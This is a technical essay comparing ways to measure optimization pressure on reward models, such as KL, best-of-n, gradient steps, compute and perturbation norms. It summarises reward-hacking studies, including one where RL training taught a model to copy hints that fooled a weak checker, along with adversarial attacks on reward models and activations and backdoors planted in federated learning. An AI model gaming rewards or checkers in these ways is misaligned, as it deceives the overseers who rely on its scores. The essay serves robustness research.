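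In their tests, the method helped most when the reward model was weak. With 8,192 samples per grade-school math problem and the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the initial model (Phi-3-Mini), while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

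Sriraman and Block argue that chi-squared looks natural in that analysis only because the error is squared. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 changes its squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects. They instead measure the reward model's error by the share of answer pairs it orders wrongly, counting a disagreement over a tie as half, and measure success by win rate against the initial policy. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

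Their variant of best-of-n, which penalizes density ratios above a cap of M, turns out to be a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice it draws N answers and picks at random from the best N/M. The guaranteed loss in win rate against a target policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

M × (share of pairs ordered wrongly) + (the target's probability beyond the cap) + 1/N.

Drawing more answers reduces only the last term. With M = 100, an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability rises to at most one in 10,000, for any N. The researchers also construct cases where the chi-squared method's loss in win rate exceeds their own method's by an arbitrarily large factor.

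Win rate doesn't measure severity, however. A disastrous answer and a slightly worse one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block prove that a small share of wrongly ordered pairs doesn't guarantee a good average gold reward. A low cap on the density ratio also blocks useful changes. A policy that always opens with a greeting the initial policy used 1% of the time has a density ratio of 100, and the ratios from several such habits multiply. The researchers point out that good policies that write long responses are unlikely to stay within any fixed cap.

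## What do gradient steps and compute measure?

Training logs usually record the number of gradient steps or the amount of compute, which measure effort rather than how far the policy has moved. Neither steps nor compute can be converted to a fixed number of nats, because the same number of steps can move a policy a long way or hardly at all.

### What one step does

An attacker who edits an input can move it along the gradient of its score:

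new input = input + η × ∇ score(input)

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Backpropagation computes this gradient exactly for the one input.

A policy-gradient step, the basic move in reinforcement learning, instead changes the weights of the model that writes the answers. The gradient of the average score is

average of score(y) × ∇ ln π(y),

where π(y) is the policy's probability of answer y, and the average is over its own answers. The algorithm never differentiates the scorer. It estimates this average from a batch of sampled answers and their scores, so each step is noisy. All prompts share the same weights, so a step based on answers to one prompt also changes the answers to others.

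Such a step can respond only to what the policy produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a toy policy that was just a table of probabilities, and tracked a trait that wasn't part of the reward. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with answer quality and declined when the correlation was negative, but it couldn't spread or decline if no answer displayed it.

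The size of a policy-gradient step depends on several settings besides the learning rate. GRPO takes a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation. If seven answers score 6 and an exploit scores 10, the exploit's adjusted score is 2.65, and it would be the same if the exploit scored 1,000. If all eight answers score the same, the group contributes nothing. Adam, a common optimizer, also rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, which is why Gao and colleagues thought rescaling their rewards would probably not affect reinforcement learning.

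A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, so a hundred steps with 16 answers each can end at a different policy from a hundred steps with 1,600 answers each. Errors from independent batches partly cancel over many steps, while the true gradient adds up.

Even without noise, the effect of a step depends on what the parameters control. Suppose a policy for the running example has one parameter, the log-odds of the exploit, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Average proxy reward is 6 + 4p, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is 4p(1 − p). The slope is 0.004 when the exploit has probability 0.001 and 1 when it has probability 0.5, so the first step is 250 times smaller than a step at 50%. If the parameter is p itself, the slope is always 4. The table gives the training time (learning rate times number of steps, for very small steps) that each version needs to raise the exploit's probability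 to 50%.

| Initial probability | KL in nats | Time, adjusting log-odds | Time, adjusting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 2.8 | 253 | 0.125 |
| One in a million | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.125 |

Making the exploit 1,000 times rarer roughly doubles the KL. Learning the exploit then takes about 1,000 times as many gradient steps if the parameter is the log-odds, but no more steps if the parameter is p. Language models are closer to the log-odds case, although the rescaling in GRPO and Adam weakens the effect.

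### From weight changes to KL

The small-change formula for KL, ½ × Σ δ(y)²/π(y), also applies to weights. A small weight change Δθ changes the probability of answer y by δ(y) ≈ π(y) × (∇ ln π(y) · Δθ). Substituting this gives

KL ≈ ½ × average of (∇ ln π(y) · Δθ)² = ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇ ln π(y) ∇ ln π(y)ᵀ over the policy's answers and over prompts. It converts a change in the weights into nats, and the result depends on the direction of the change.

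For example, a policy might have two parameters: the log-odds of opening with a greeting, which it does half the time, and the log-odds of giving the exploit, which it does once in 1,000 tries. If the two choices are independent, F is diagonal, with entries p(1 − p), where p is the probability of each behavior. The entries are then 0.25 and about 0.001.

Increasing the first parameter by 0.1 raises the probability of the greeting from 50% to 52.5% and gives a KL of ½ × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00125 nats. Increasing the second by 0.1 raises the probability of the exploit from 0.100% to 0.111% and gives a KL of 0.000005 nats. The two policies are equally far from the starting policy in weight space, but their KLs differ by a factor of 250.

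Some parameter changes produce no KL divergence. LoRA trains small add-on matrices while the original weights stay fixed. It adds the product of two of these matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. Doubling one and halving the other changes the parameters but not their product, so every answer stays as likely as before.

The formula fails for large changes, especially for rare exploits. Raising an exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 increases its log-odds by 6.9. With F fixed at its initial value, the formula gives a KL of 0.024 nats, but the actual KL is 2.76 nats, more than 100 times higher. The relevant entry of F grows from 0.001 to 0.25 during this change, so a developer who measured F only at the start would greatly underestimate the KL.

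### Why KL grows with the square of the number of steps

In training without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. The Fisher formula gives this result if every step makes the same weight change s. After k steps the total change is ks, so

KL ≈ ½k² × sᵀFs.

A policy at 1 nat after 100 steps would then reach about 4 nats after 200 and 9 nats after 300. If each step went in an independent random direction, most of the movement would cancel and KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The roughly quadratic growth suggests that successive updates mostly pushed in the same direction.

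*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) provides more recent evidence of steady movement in weight space, covering eight language models and seven training algorithms. A single leading component of the weight update accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and this component changed linearly during training. Extrapolating the final update from an early stretch of training made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. Linear movement would make KL quadratic in the number of steps as long as F stayed about the same. The rest of the update could still add KL, even if it hardly affected performance.

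PPO slows the growth by penalizing KL from a recent policy. This limits each update but doesn't determine how far the run ends from the initial policy. Suppose each of 100 updates has a KL of 0.001 nats from the policy before it. The run ends about 10 nats from the initial policy if all the updates go in the same direction, but only about 0.1 nats from it if their directions are independent. Gao and colleagues also found that this penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on KL from the initial policy, and they didn't know why.

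DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, dropped the explicit KL penalty. Without it, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward its starting point, so developers who want to know how far the policy has moved have to measure it.

### Path length

Bai and colleagues suggested replacing √KL with a length in Fisher geometry. A small step has length √(ΔθᵀFΔθ), where F is the Fisher information matrix. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, with F recomputed at each step. For a single small step, the length equals √(2 KL). The path length also equals √(2 KL) for large changes when scores are normally distributed and the policy moves by exponential reweighting.

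Path length has some advantages over √KL. It is the same in both directions, it doesn't depend on how the parameters are written, and the lengths of consecutive stretches add up exactly.

Path length also counts movement that cancels. In the PPO example, the total path length of the 100 updates is about 4.5 in both cases, but the final KL is 10 nats if the updates line up and 0.1 nats if they don't. Path length is closer to a measure of effort. It can also depend on how often the developer saves the policy. If the developer compares only the first and last policies in the second case, the length is about 0.45.

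The shortest path between two policies avoids this problem, since it depends only on the endpoints. For an exploit whose probability rises from p to q while the relative odds among other answers stay the same, its length is

2 × (arcsin √q − arcsin √p).

Raising an exploit's probability from one in 1,000 to 50% gives a length of 1.51, and raising it from one in a million to 50% gives 1.57. Starting from zero also gives 1.57, although the KL is then infinite. This length therefore barely depends on how rare an exploit was, which makes it a poor warning sign for outputs that the initial policy almost never produced.

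### From 39% to 97% in 320 responses

How often a behavior occurs at the start of training can matter more than the number of steps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. The model had to replace six digits according to a rule table and give the 12-digit result, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

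The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with no KL penalty. Each round used 16 responses (320 in total) and took at most one optimizer step. On new test prompts, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose from 39.1% to 97.2%.

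The least KL for this change is

0.972 × ln(0.972/0.391) + 0.028 × ln(0.028/0.609) ≈ 0.89 − 0.09 = 0.80 nats.

The starting rate comes from 128 responses, so sampling error alone could move the figure by about 0.1 nats either way. With a second training mixture, accepted errors rose from 49.2% to 98.3%, which implies a KL divergence of at least 0.62 nats.

Best-of-5 would have achieved almost the same proxy reward, but it would have left the ratio of correct answers to wrong answers that the checker accepts unchanged, because the checker scores both equally. The last row of this table is a calculation that assumes every prompt had the average starting rates.

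| | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Least KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% | 0 |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.80 |
| GRPO with audits | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.97 |
| Best-of-5 (calculated) | 99.7% | 44% | 56% | 0.35 |

The audited runs used the same 20 rounds and 320 responses as ordinary GRPO, but the researchers revealed the true correctness of about a quarter of the accepted answers, 72 per run on average, and used these labels to steer each update away from errors. Accepted errors fell to 4.4%. The final proxy reward was nearly the same as in ordinary GRPO, and the least KL was slightly higher. Neither these figures nor the number of rounds and responses shows whether a run learned the task or learned to copy the hint.

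Moya and colleagues explain the growth of errors with two terms. The first pulls the policy toward accepted errors in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. The second depends on whether the changes that make correct answers likelier than rejected ones also favor errors over correct answers. It can strengthen or oppose the first. The derivation assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which the language model runs didn't have.

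The two language model mixtures differed in more than their starting rates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the starting rate. A simpler simulation, with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each, isolates it better. Its checker initially accepts two thirds of the policy's answers. When errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, correctness improved throughout the recorded training. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. This held for a policy with fixed features and for a small neural network.

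The researchers had planted the copied hints, so the 320 responses only amplified a behavior that was already common. If hint-copying had started at one in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 320 draws from the initial policy would have been 27%. At one in a million, the chance would have been 0.03%, and the 20 rounds would almost certainly have had nothing to amplify.

### Counting operations

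Measuring compute lets us compare the resources used by searches that have no other unit in common. Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per parameter for each token. Computing gradients for an input takes about two more, and computing gradients for the weights another two.

Suppose the policy and the reward model each have 7 billion parameters and answers are 300 tokens long. Ignoring the prompt, the costs are roughly:

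| Search | Operations |
|---|---|
| Write and score one candidate for best-of-n | 8.4 × 10¹² |
| Take one gradient step on an input to the reward model | 8.4 × 10¹² |
| Write, score and train on one answer | 2.1 × 10¹³ |

Best-of-1,000 on one prompt then takes as much compute as 1,000 gradient steps on one input, or as training the policy on 400 answers. Researchers can also evaluate robustness by measuring how an attack's success rate rises with the number of operations it uses. This is fairer than comparing attacks by their number of steps, and it applies to both input-space and weight-space search.

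The same amount of compute can yield very different amounts of information. An image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. An attacker with access to the scorer's weights can compute the gradient for all of them with about twice the compute needed to score the image. An attacker who can see only scores could estimate the same gradient by changing each number separately, but this would take about 75,000 times as much compute. An amount of compute that is too small for a harmful attack using only scores may therefore be more than enough for an attacker with gradient access.

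Counting operations also doesn't show how many inputs a search serves. Training on 100,000 answers takes as much compute as best-of-1,000 on 250 prompts. Once trained, the policy writes each answer in a single attempt, whereas best-of-1,000 takes 2,000 times as much compute for every new prompt. Some input attacks can also be reused. The "Thought process:" opener fooled judges on many different questions, so after it was found, each further use took almost no extra compute. Any comparison by compute therefore needs to state how many prompts the compute is spread over.

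### Training variety at fixed compute

The same amount of compute can also favor different behavior depending on the tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

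For example, suppose a run samples 100,000 answers, split evenly across environments, and an exploit works in only one environment, where the initial policy produces it once in 1,000 tries. With 10 environments, the initial policy would produce the exploit about 10 times. With 1,000 environments, the expected number is 0.1, so training would probably never reinforce it. A general strategy that starts at the same frequency in every environment would appear about 100 times in either case.

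*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward rather than just about the task. In this model, enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. The boundary beyond which reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

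## Can an input perturbation budget be converted into KL?

A perturbation budget converts into KL only if the inputs have a probability distribution. A single edited image doesn't have one, so the usual conversion adds random noise to the image, and the number of nats depends on how much noise the analyst adds. For text, the initial policy already gives every sequence a probability, so the conversion is the sequence's surprisal, the negative log of that probability.

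### What a norm budget limits

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, then limit δ by one of two norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, allows every number to change by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few numbers or spread it over many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the example that a Euclidean budget of 1 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8.

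Converting one norm into the other requires knowing how many values change. A 32×32 color image contains 3,072 numbers, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. In a 224×224 color image, the same change has a length of 12.2.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines the perturbation ball as the set of all points the adversary may choose. The budget limits which points an attack can try but doesn't measure how much searching it does, so one random guess and 10,000 gradient steps can have the same budget. Cohen and colleagues point out that one attack's failure doesn't show that every attack would fail, and that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had seemed to work. A robustness certificate proves that no point in the ball changes the classifier's answer, so it covers even an exhaustive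 search.

A search inside the ball can be measured in bits. With a budget of 8/255, each color value can take up to 17 levels, so the ball around a 32 by 32 color image contains up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. If a fraction p of them fool the scorer, selecting one of those from a uniform distribution over the ball takes −log₂ p bits. But the uniform distribution is the analyst's choice, and p may be too small to estimate by sampling.

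### How noise turns distance into nats

Suppose the scorer adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number before it scores an image. The original image x then gives a cloud of noisy images centered on x, and the edited image gives a cloud of the same shape centered on x + δ. At any noisy image z, the log of the density ratio between the second cloud and the first is

[ ‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖² ] / (2σ²).

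KL is the average of this over noisy copies of the edited image, which have the form z = x + δ + ε, where ε is the noise. The bracket becomes ‖δ + ε‖² − ‖ε‖², or ‖δ‖² + 2δ·ε. The noise averages zero, so the last term drops out:

KL = ‖δ‖² / (2σ²).

√KL is therefore proportional to the Euclidean distance between the two images. The formula matches the earlier result for normally distributed scores, λ²/2, with ‖δ‖/σ in place of λ. Unlike most KL divergences, this one is the same in both directions.

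| Perturbation | Euclidean length | KL at σ = 0.25 | KL at σ = 0.5 | KL at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of length 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 8/255 on every value, 32 × 32 image | 1.74 | 24.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 on every value, 224 × 224 image | 6.09 | 296 | 74 | 18.5 |

The last two rows assume the attacker uses the full budget on every value. KL adds up across values, so changing only half of them would halve the total.

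Large images have high figures in this table partly because the comparison holds σ fixed. Cohen and colleagues argue that a higher-resolution image can tolerate more noise before its content becomes unrecognizable. Increasing the resolution from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 makes the L2 norm of a uniform change four times as large, and if σ also becomes four times as large, the KL stays the same.

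The direction of the shift doesn't affect KL, but it greatly affects the score. Suppose the scorer is a fixed weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers. A shift along the gradient changes its score about 55 times (roughly √3,072) as much as a typical random shift with the same length and therefore the same KL. The gradient shift raises the noisy score by exactly √(2 KL) standard deviations. This is the limit derived earlier, so for this scorer no other change with the same KL can raise the score more.

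### Randomized smoothing

Adding noise is also a defense. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how large a shift in the image can be without changing that answer.

With two classes, suppose the classifier gives the winning label to a fraction p of the noisy copies of the original image. After a shift δ, it still gives that label to at least a fraction

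Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the copies, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes. This worst case turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and for that classifier the expression is exact. The winner can't change while the fraction stays above one half, so the vote is safe for any shift shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

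Since ‖δ‖/σ equals √(2 KL), a classifier that gives the same label to a fraction p of noisy copies can withstand ½Φ⁻¹(p)² nats at any noise level σ. For p = 0.99, that is 2.7 nats, or a pixel distance of 0.58 at σ = 0.25 and 2.33 at σ = 1.

An earlier proof, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), uses divergences directly. It first finds the smallest Rényi divergence between two label distributions whose most likely labels differ. Passing noisy images through a classifier can't increase the divergence between them, so if that divergence is below the minimum, the most likely label must be the same for both. For Gaussian noise, the Rényi divergence of order α is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), which is α times the KL.

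At p = 99%, this argument certifies a distance of 1.80σ using KL alone and 1.91σ using the best α, while the exact answer is 2.33σ. A proof that uses only KL must hold for every pair of distributions with that KL, including pairs that change the vote more than a Gaussian shift can. KL therefore leaves out information that affects the outcome, even when the conversion is exact.

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee at the given radius. They list the noise level that worked best for each radius, and the table adds the KL.

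| Radius | σ | KL in nats | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 12% | 44% |

The first two rows have the same KL but differ by 12 percentage points in certified accuracy. The third has a higher KL than the fourth and also a higher certified accuracy. More noise lowers the KL of a given shift but hides details needed for classification. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each noise level, so the scorer changes with the noise level. In the rows that share the σ = 0.5 classifier, the larger KL goes with lower accuracy, as expected.

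Certifying more nats takes many more noisy copies, because a classifier might give the same label to every copy drawn so far and still fail on rare ones. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a distance of 4σ, or 8 nats, takes around 100,000 copies even in the most favorable case. The number of nats a developer can certify therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, much as the KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n.

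The amount of computation needed is still a problem. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image to certify a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5, which is only 0.04 nats, and reached a certified accuracy of 56%. They propose a check that takes less computation, with one pass through the model for the certification itself. Its guarantee limits the average rate of wrong approvals and no longer covers each image individually.

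### The analyst's choice of σ

An analyst can give the same perturbation any positive KL by choosing σ. The full 8/255 change to a 32 by 32 image has a KL of 24 nats at σ = 0.25, 10 nats at σ = 0.39 and 1.5 nats at σ = 1, and the attack itself doesn't determine which σ to use. Li and colleagues note that the best σ isn't obvious even for certification, because more noise extends the guarantee for a given vote but makes the vote less decisive. A developer's choice of σ reflects a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and there is no reason to expect the resulting KL to match that of a language model's policy.

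Without noise, the KL is infinite because the edited image has probability zero under a distribution that always gives the original. This is true even if the attacker changes one pixel by one intensity level.

An analyst also can't take an attack on an ordinary classifier and add the noise afterwards just to obtain a KL value, because the noise changes the scorer. Cohen and colleagues describe smoothing as using large random perturbations to drown out small adversarial ones, so an attack that fools the original classifier may fail against the noisy version, which is the one the KL value applies to.

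### Image generators that start from noise

The choice of σ is less arbitrary when random noise is already part of the system. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and removing it step by step. A search can adjust the starting noise to raise a reward model's score for the finished image without changing the generator's weights.

*Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) trains a small network to shift the starting noise. The training penalty is half the average squared length of the shift, which is the formula above with σ = 1. Because the generator is a fixed function, the KL between the shifted and original images can't exceed the KL between the shifted and original noise. The penalty therefore approximates an upper bound on the KL between the images, which is too hard to compute directly for this kind of generator.

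The approximation requires the shift to vary slowly from one noise vector to the next. For example, if we flip the sign of every noise value, half the average squared length of the shift gives an estimate of 2 nats for every number in the vector. But the true KL is zero, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and flipping it leaves its distribution unchanged.

The researchers compared their method with selection, per-image search and training the model's weights. The table gives results for one fast generator, SANA-Sprint, on a benchmark that tests whether images match their prompts.

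| Method | Benchmark score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.67 | not listed |
| Learned noise shift | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Best-of-n | 0.79 | 15 |
| Gradient search on each image's noise | 0.81 | 30 |

Fine-tuning used the same reward as the learned shift but made the images match their prompts less well. This comparison of input search with weight search is useful, but it isn't at equal KL, since nobody could measure the KL of the fine-tuned generator.

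Gradient search on the noise can also exploit a reward model severely. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, found that it sometimes produced high-reward images outside the original generator's range, so they added a penalty for noise that doesn't look random. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, found that this method still exploited the reward. When they asked for an image of a fly and optimized an aesthetic score, the result scored well but contained no fly. When they optimized for darkness, the images became almost black and left out a white cat the prompt asked for. They expect best-of-n to miss many of the rare high-reward images that gradient search can find.

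Zhai and colleagues also prove that two starting noise vectors can be close together and still lead to very different distributions of images. This is consistent with the upper bound that Eyring and colleagues use, because that bound is for overlapping distributions of starting noise. Two different fixed noise vectors have an infinite KL between them, however close they are, so the bound doesn't limit how different the images can be. A developer who measures only how far the search moved one noise vector can't tell from that distance how unusual the image will be.

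### Noise on weights

The same formula works for weights. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses it to protect federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. An attacker who controls some participants can send updates that plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer whenever it appears in an input.

In each round, the server limits the norm of the combined weights and adds Gaussian noise to them. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and chooses each answer by a vote among them. If the backdoor moved the final weights by a vector Δw, the KL between the noisy backdoored model and the noisy clean one is ‖Δw‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the copies. The experiments used σ = 0.01, so moving the weights a distance of 0.02 gives 2 nats.

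One of the proof's two parts bounds the KL that the attack can cause, given how many participants the attacker controls, how much of their data is poisoned and how much they amplify their updates. The bound shrinks during later rounds of clean training, because each round of clipping and noise erases some of the difference the attack made. If the norm limit used for clipping equals the noise level, each clean round multiplies the bound by 0.68, and ten rounds cut it to about 2% of its starting value.

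The second part shows that the vote can't change while the KL is below

−ln[ 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two answers. With shares of 99% and 1%, this is 1.6 nats. It is the same threshold that the KL argument gives for noise on images, where it corresponds to the distance of 1.80σ. So with Gaussian noise on both, an image edit and a weight change do have a common unit, and the same number of nats guarantees that the vote won't change.

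But this KL is between distributions over weights, while the KL that developers measure in RLHF is between distributions over answers. In the earlier Fisher formula, the added noise replaces F with 1/σ² in every direction, so weight changes of the same length have the same KL. Changing the LoRA matrices without changing their product would add nats here, although every answer would stay as likely as before. And σ is again a setting that the analyst chooses.

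The proof also assumes a convex loss, which rules out neural networks with hidden layers. Xie and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, using loan data and images of handwritten characters. The voting idea might still work for a language model, but their limit on the attack's KL wouldn't apply.

### Text and surprisal

A reward model for text scores the output of a language model, so the initial policy provides the distribution that images lack. If a policy always outputs one sequence, its KL from the initial policy is that sequence's surprisal, as in the running example. The conversion therefore needs no added noise, and its unit is the same as for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

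Kwa and colleagues measured this for a search over tokens. They attacked Starling 7B-alpha, one of the open reward models whose score distributions they had sampled. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tests them. They ran 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, which took about 8 hours on one GPU.

The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from Llama 2-chat, the initial policy. The sequence's surprisal under Llama 2-chat was about 1,340 nats, or 10.1 nats per token. If each token were picked uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, the surprisal would be 10.4 nats per token. Llama 2-chat was therefore about as unlikely to produce this sequence as random picking would be.

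A policy could use the sequence occasionally. If it gives the sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, then

KL ≈ 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

The average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019 points. The paper reports 0.02571, which is the result of adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. The average for ordinary text may have been −0.3329, with the minus sign missing from the formula, but the gain is tiny either way.

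At the same KL, selection raises the average score far more than using one sequence 1% of the time. Keeping only the top 1 in 630,000 answers has a KL of 13.35 nats, and so does best-of-n with n at about 1.7 million. If scores are normally distributed, which is roughly what the researchers saw for Llama's text, this best-of-n raises the average score by about 5 standard deviations. A sequence used 1% of the time would have to score 500 standard deviations above average to produce the same increase.

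Input search is inefficient per nat by this result, but the number of nats doesn't determine how much computation a gradient search needs. The search built this sequence in 1,000 iterations, while best-of-n would need about 10⁵⁸² draws to find it. Reinforcement learning would also practically never sample the sequence at the start of training, so it could reach it only through a chain of intermediate outputs that each raised the reward.

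A KL limit of 10 nats would still allow a policy to produce the sequence about 0.75% of the time. An ordinary training run is protected mainly because the policy never produces it.

The 1,340 nats also don't measure how badly the reward model failed. The sequence scored only 1.9 points above average, whereas the gibberish Zhang and colleagues found for a different reward model scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a small part of the space and can't rule out sequences with much higher scores. One run of one attack is weak evidence that Starling has no severe flaws, but it clearly shows that an output can be extremely far from the policy without being a good exploit.

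Surprisal works as a unit for input search here because the model under attack takes a policy's outputs as its input, and the policy gives those outputs exact probabilities. If an attacker instead edits a user's prompt to make a chatbot misbehave, the natural default is the distribution of prompts that users write, which has no known exact formula. An analyst could estimate that distribution with a language model, but the surprisal would then depend on which model was used, much as it depends on σ for images.

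### Counting the bits an attacker controls

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) uses a different kind of bit. A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its activations, before processing it further. Fort changed these numbers for the first few tokens to try to force the model to continue with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations it changed.

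To compare models, Fort counts the bits the attacker controls and the bits of output they force. In Pythia-1.4B, each token has 2,048 activations of 16 bits, so controlling one token's activations gives the attacker 32,768 bits. That was enough to force about 128 output tokens. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits, so the forced output came to about 2,000 bits. The attacker therefore needed about 16 bits of input for each bit of output.

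This ratio was between 15 and 25 for five Pythia models, the largest of which had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Replacing whole tokens is a much weaker attack because a token offers only 15.6 bits. In the smallest Pythia model, forcing one output token took about 8 input tokens, but that is still only about 8 input bits per output bit, compared with 22 for activations. Fort takes the similarity between these two ratios as support for the idea that models are easy to attack when the attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has.

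Fort's input bits count degrees of freedom. Each activation counts as 16 bits however much the attacker changes it, and Fort set no limit on the size of the changes. A KL or norm budget would distinguish a small change from a large one. Fort's count distinguishes an attack on 10 activations from an attack on 2,000, even if both changes have the same Euclidean length and therefore the same KL under Gaussian noise.

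The output bits are closer to the units used so far. They equal the surprisal of the forced sequence when every token is equally likely, so 2,000 bits is a surprisal of about 1,390 nats. Surprisal is usually calculated from the model's own probabilities, which would typically give random tokens a higher figure.

The ratio of input bits to output bits varies between models, though. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and the same 2,048 activations per token, but Phi-1 took 49 bits of input per bit of output and Phi-1.5 took 27. Pythia-1.4B, also with 2,048 activations per token, took 16. A developer would therefore have to attack each model to learn its ratio. The tests also measured control over random tokens, and the results may not carry over to raising a reward model's score.

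## Does any single measure predict exploitation in both settings?

None of the measures introduced so far passes all three tests for a common unit. The table below shows how each measure does on each test, assuming the same scorer and initial policy.

| Measure | Applies to both kinds of search? | Equal value, equal exploitation? | Measurable in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size | No, input edits only | No | Yes |
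| log n | No, selection only | No | Yes |
| KL | Yes for text; for images, only with added noise | No, best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ | Yes |
| √KL | As for KL | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Largest density ratio | As for KL | No, harmless habits also raise it | Poorly, since samples can miss the largest ratio |
| Gradient steps | In name only | No | Yes |
| Compute | Yes | No | Yes |
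| Proxy reward | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Surprisal of the exploit | Text only | No | Only for known exploits |

Taking the square root of KL makes reward curves straighter, but it can't fix KL's failure on the second test, because two policies with the same KL also have the same √KL. Surprisal also fails that test, because it is a property of the exploit and stays the same however hard anyone searches.

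Proxy reward comes closest to predicting exploitation in both settings. Every search has one, and in the experiment by Gao and colleagues it matched best-of-n with reinforcement learning better than KL did. But an experiment with image generators shows that proxy reward can still be misleading. In *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025) ran several searches against PickScore, a learned model of which images people prefer. One was the gradient search by Tang and colleagues, which adjusts the noise injected while the generator makes an image. Kim and colleagues' own method instead adjusts the numbers that represent an empty prompt, which the generator uses as a baseline, and penalizes KL from the original generator.

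| Method | PickScore (optimized) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.218 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| Gradient search on the noise | 0.289 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
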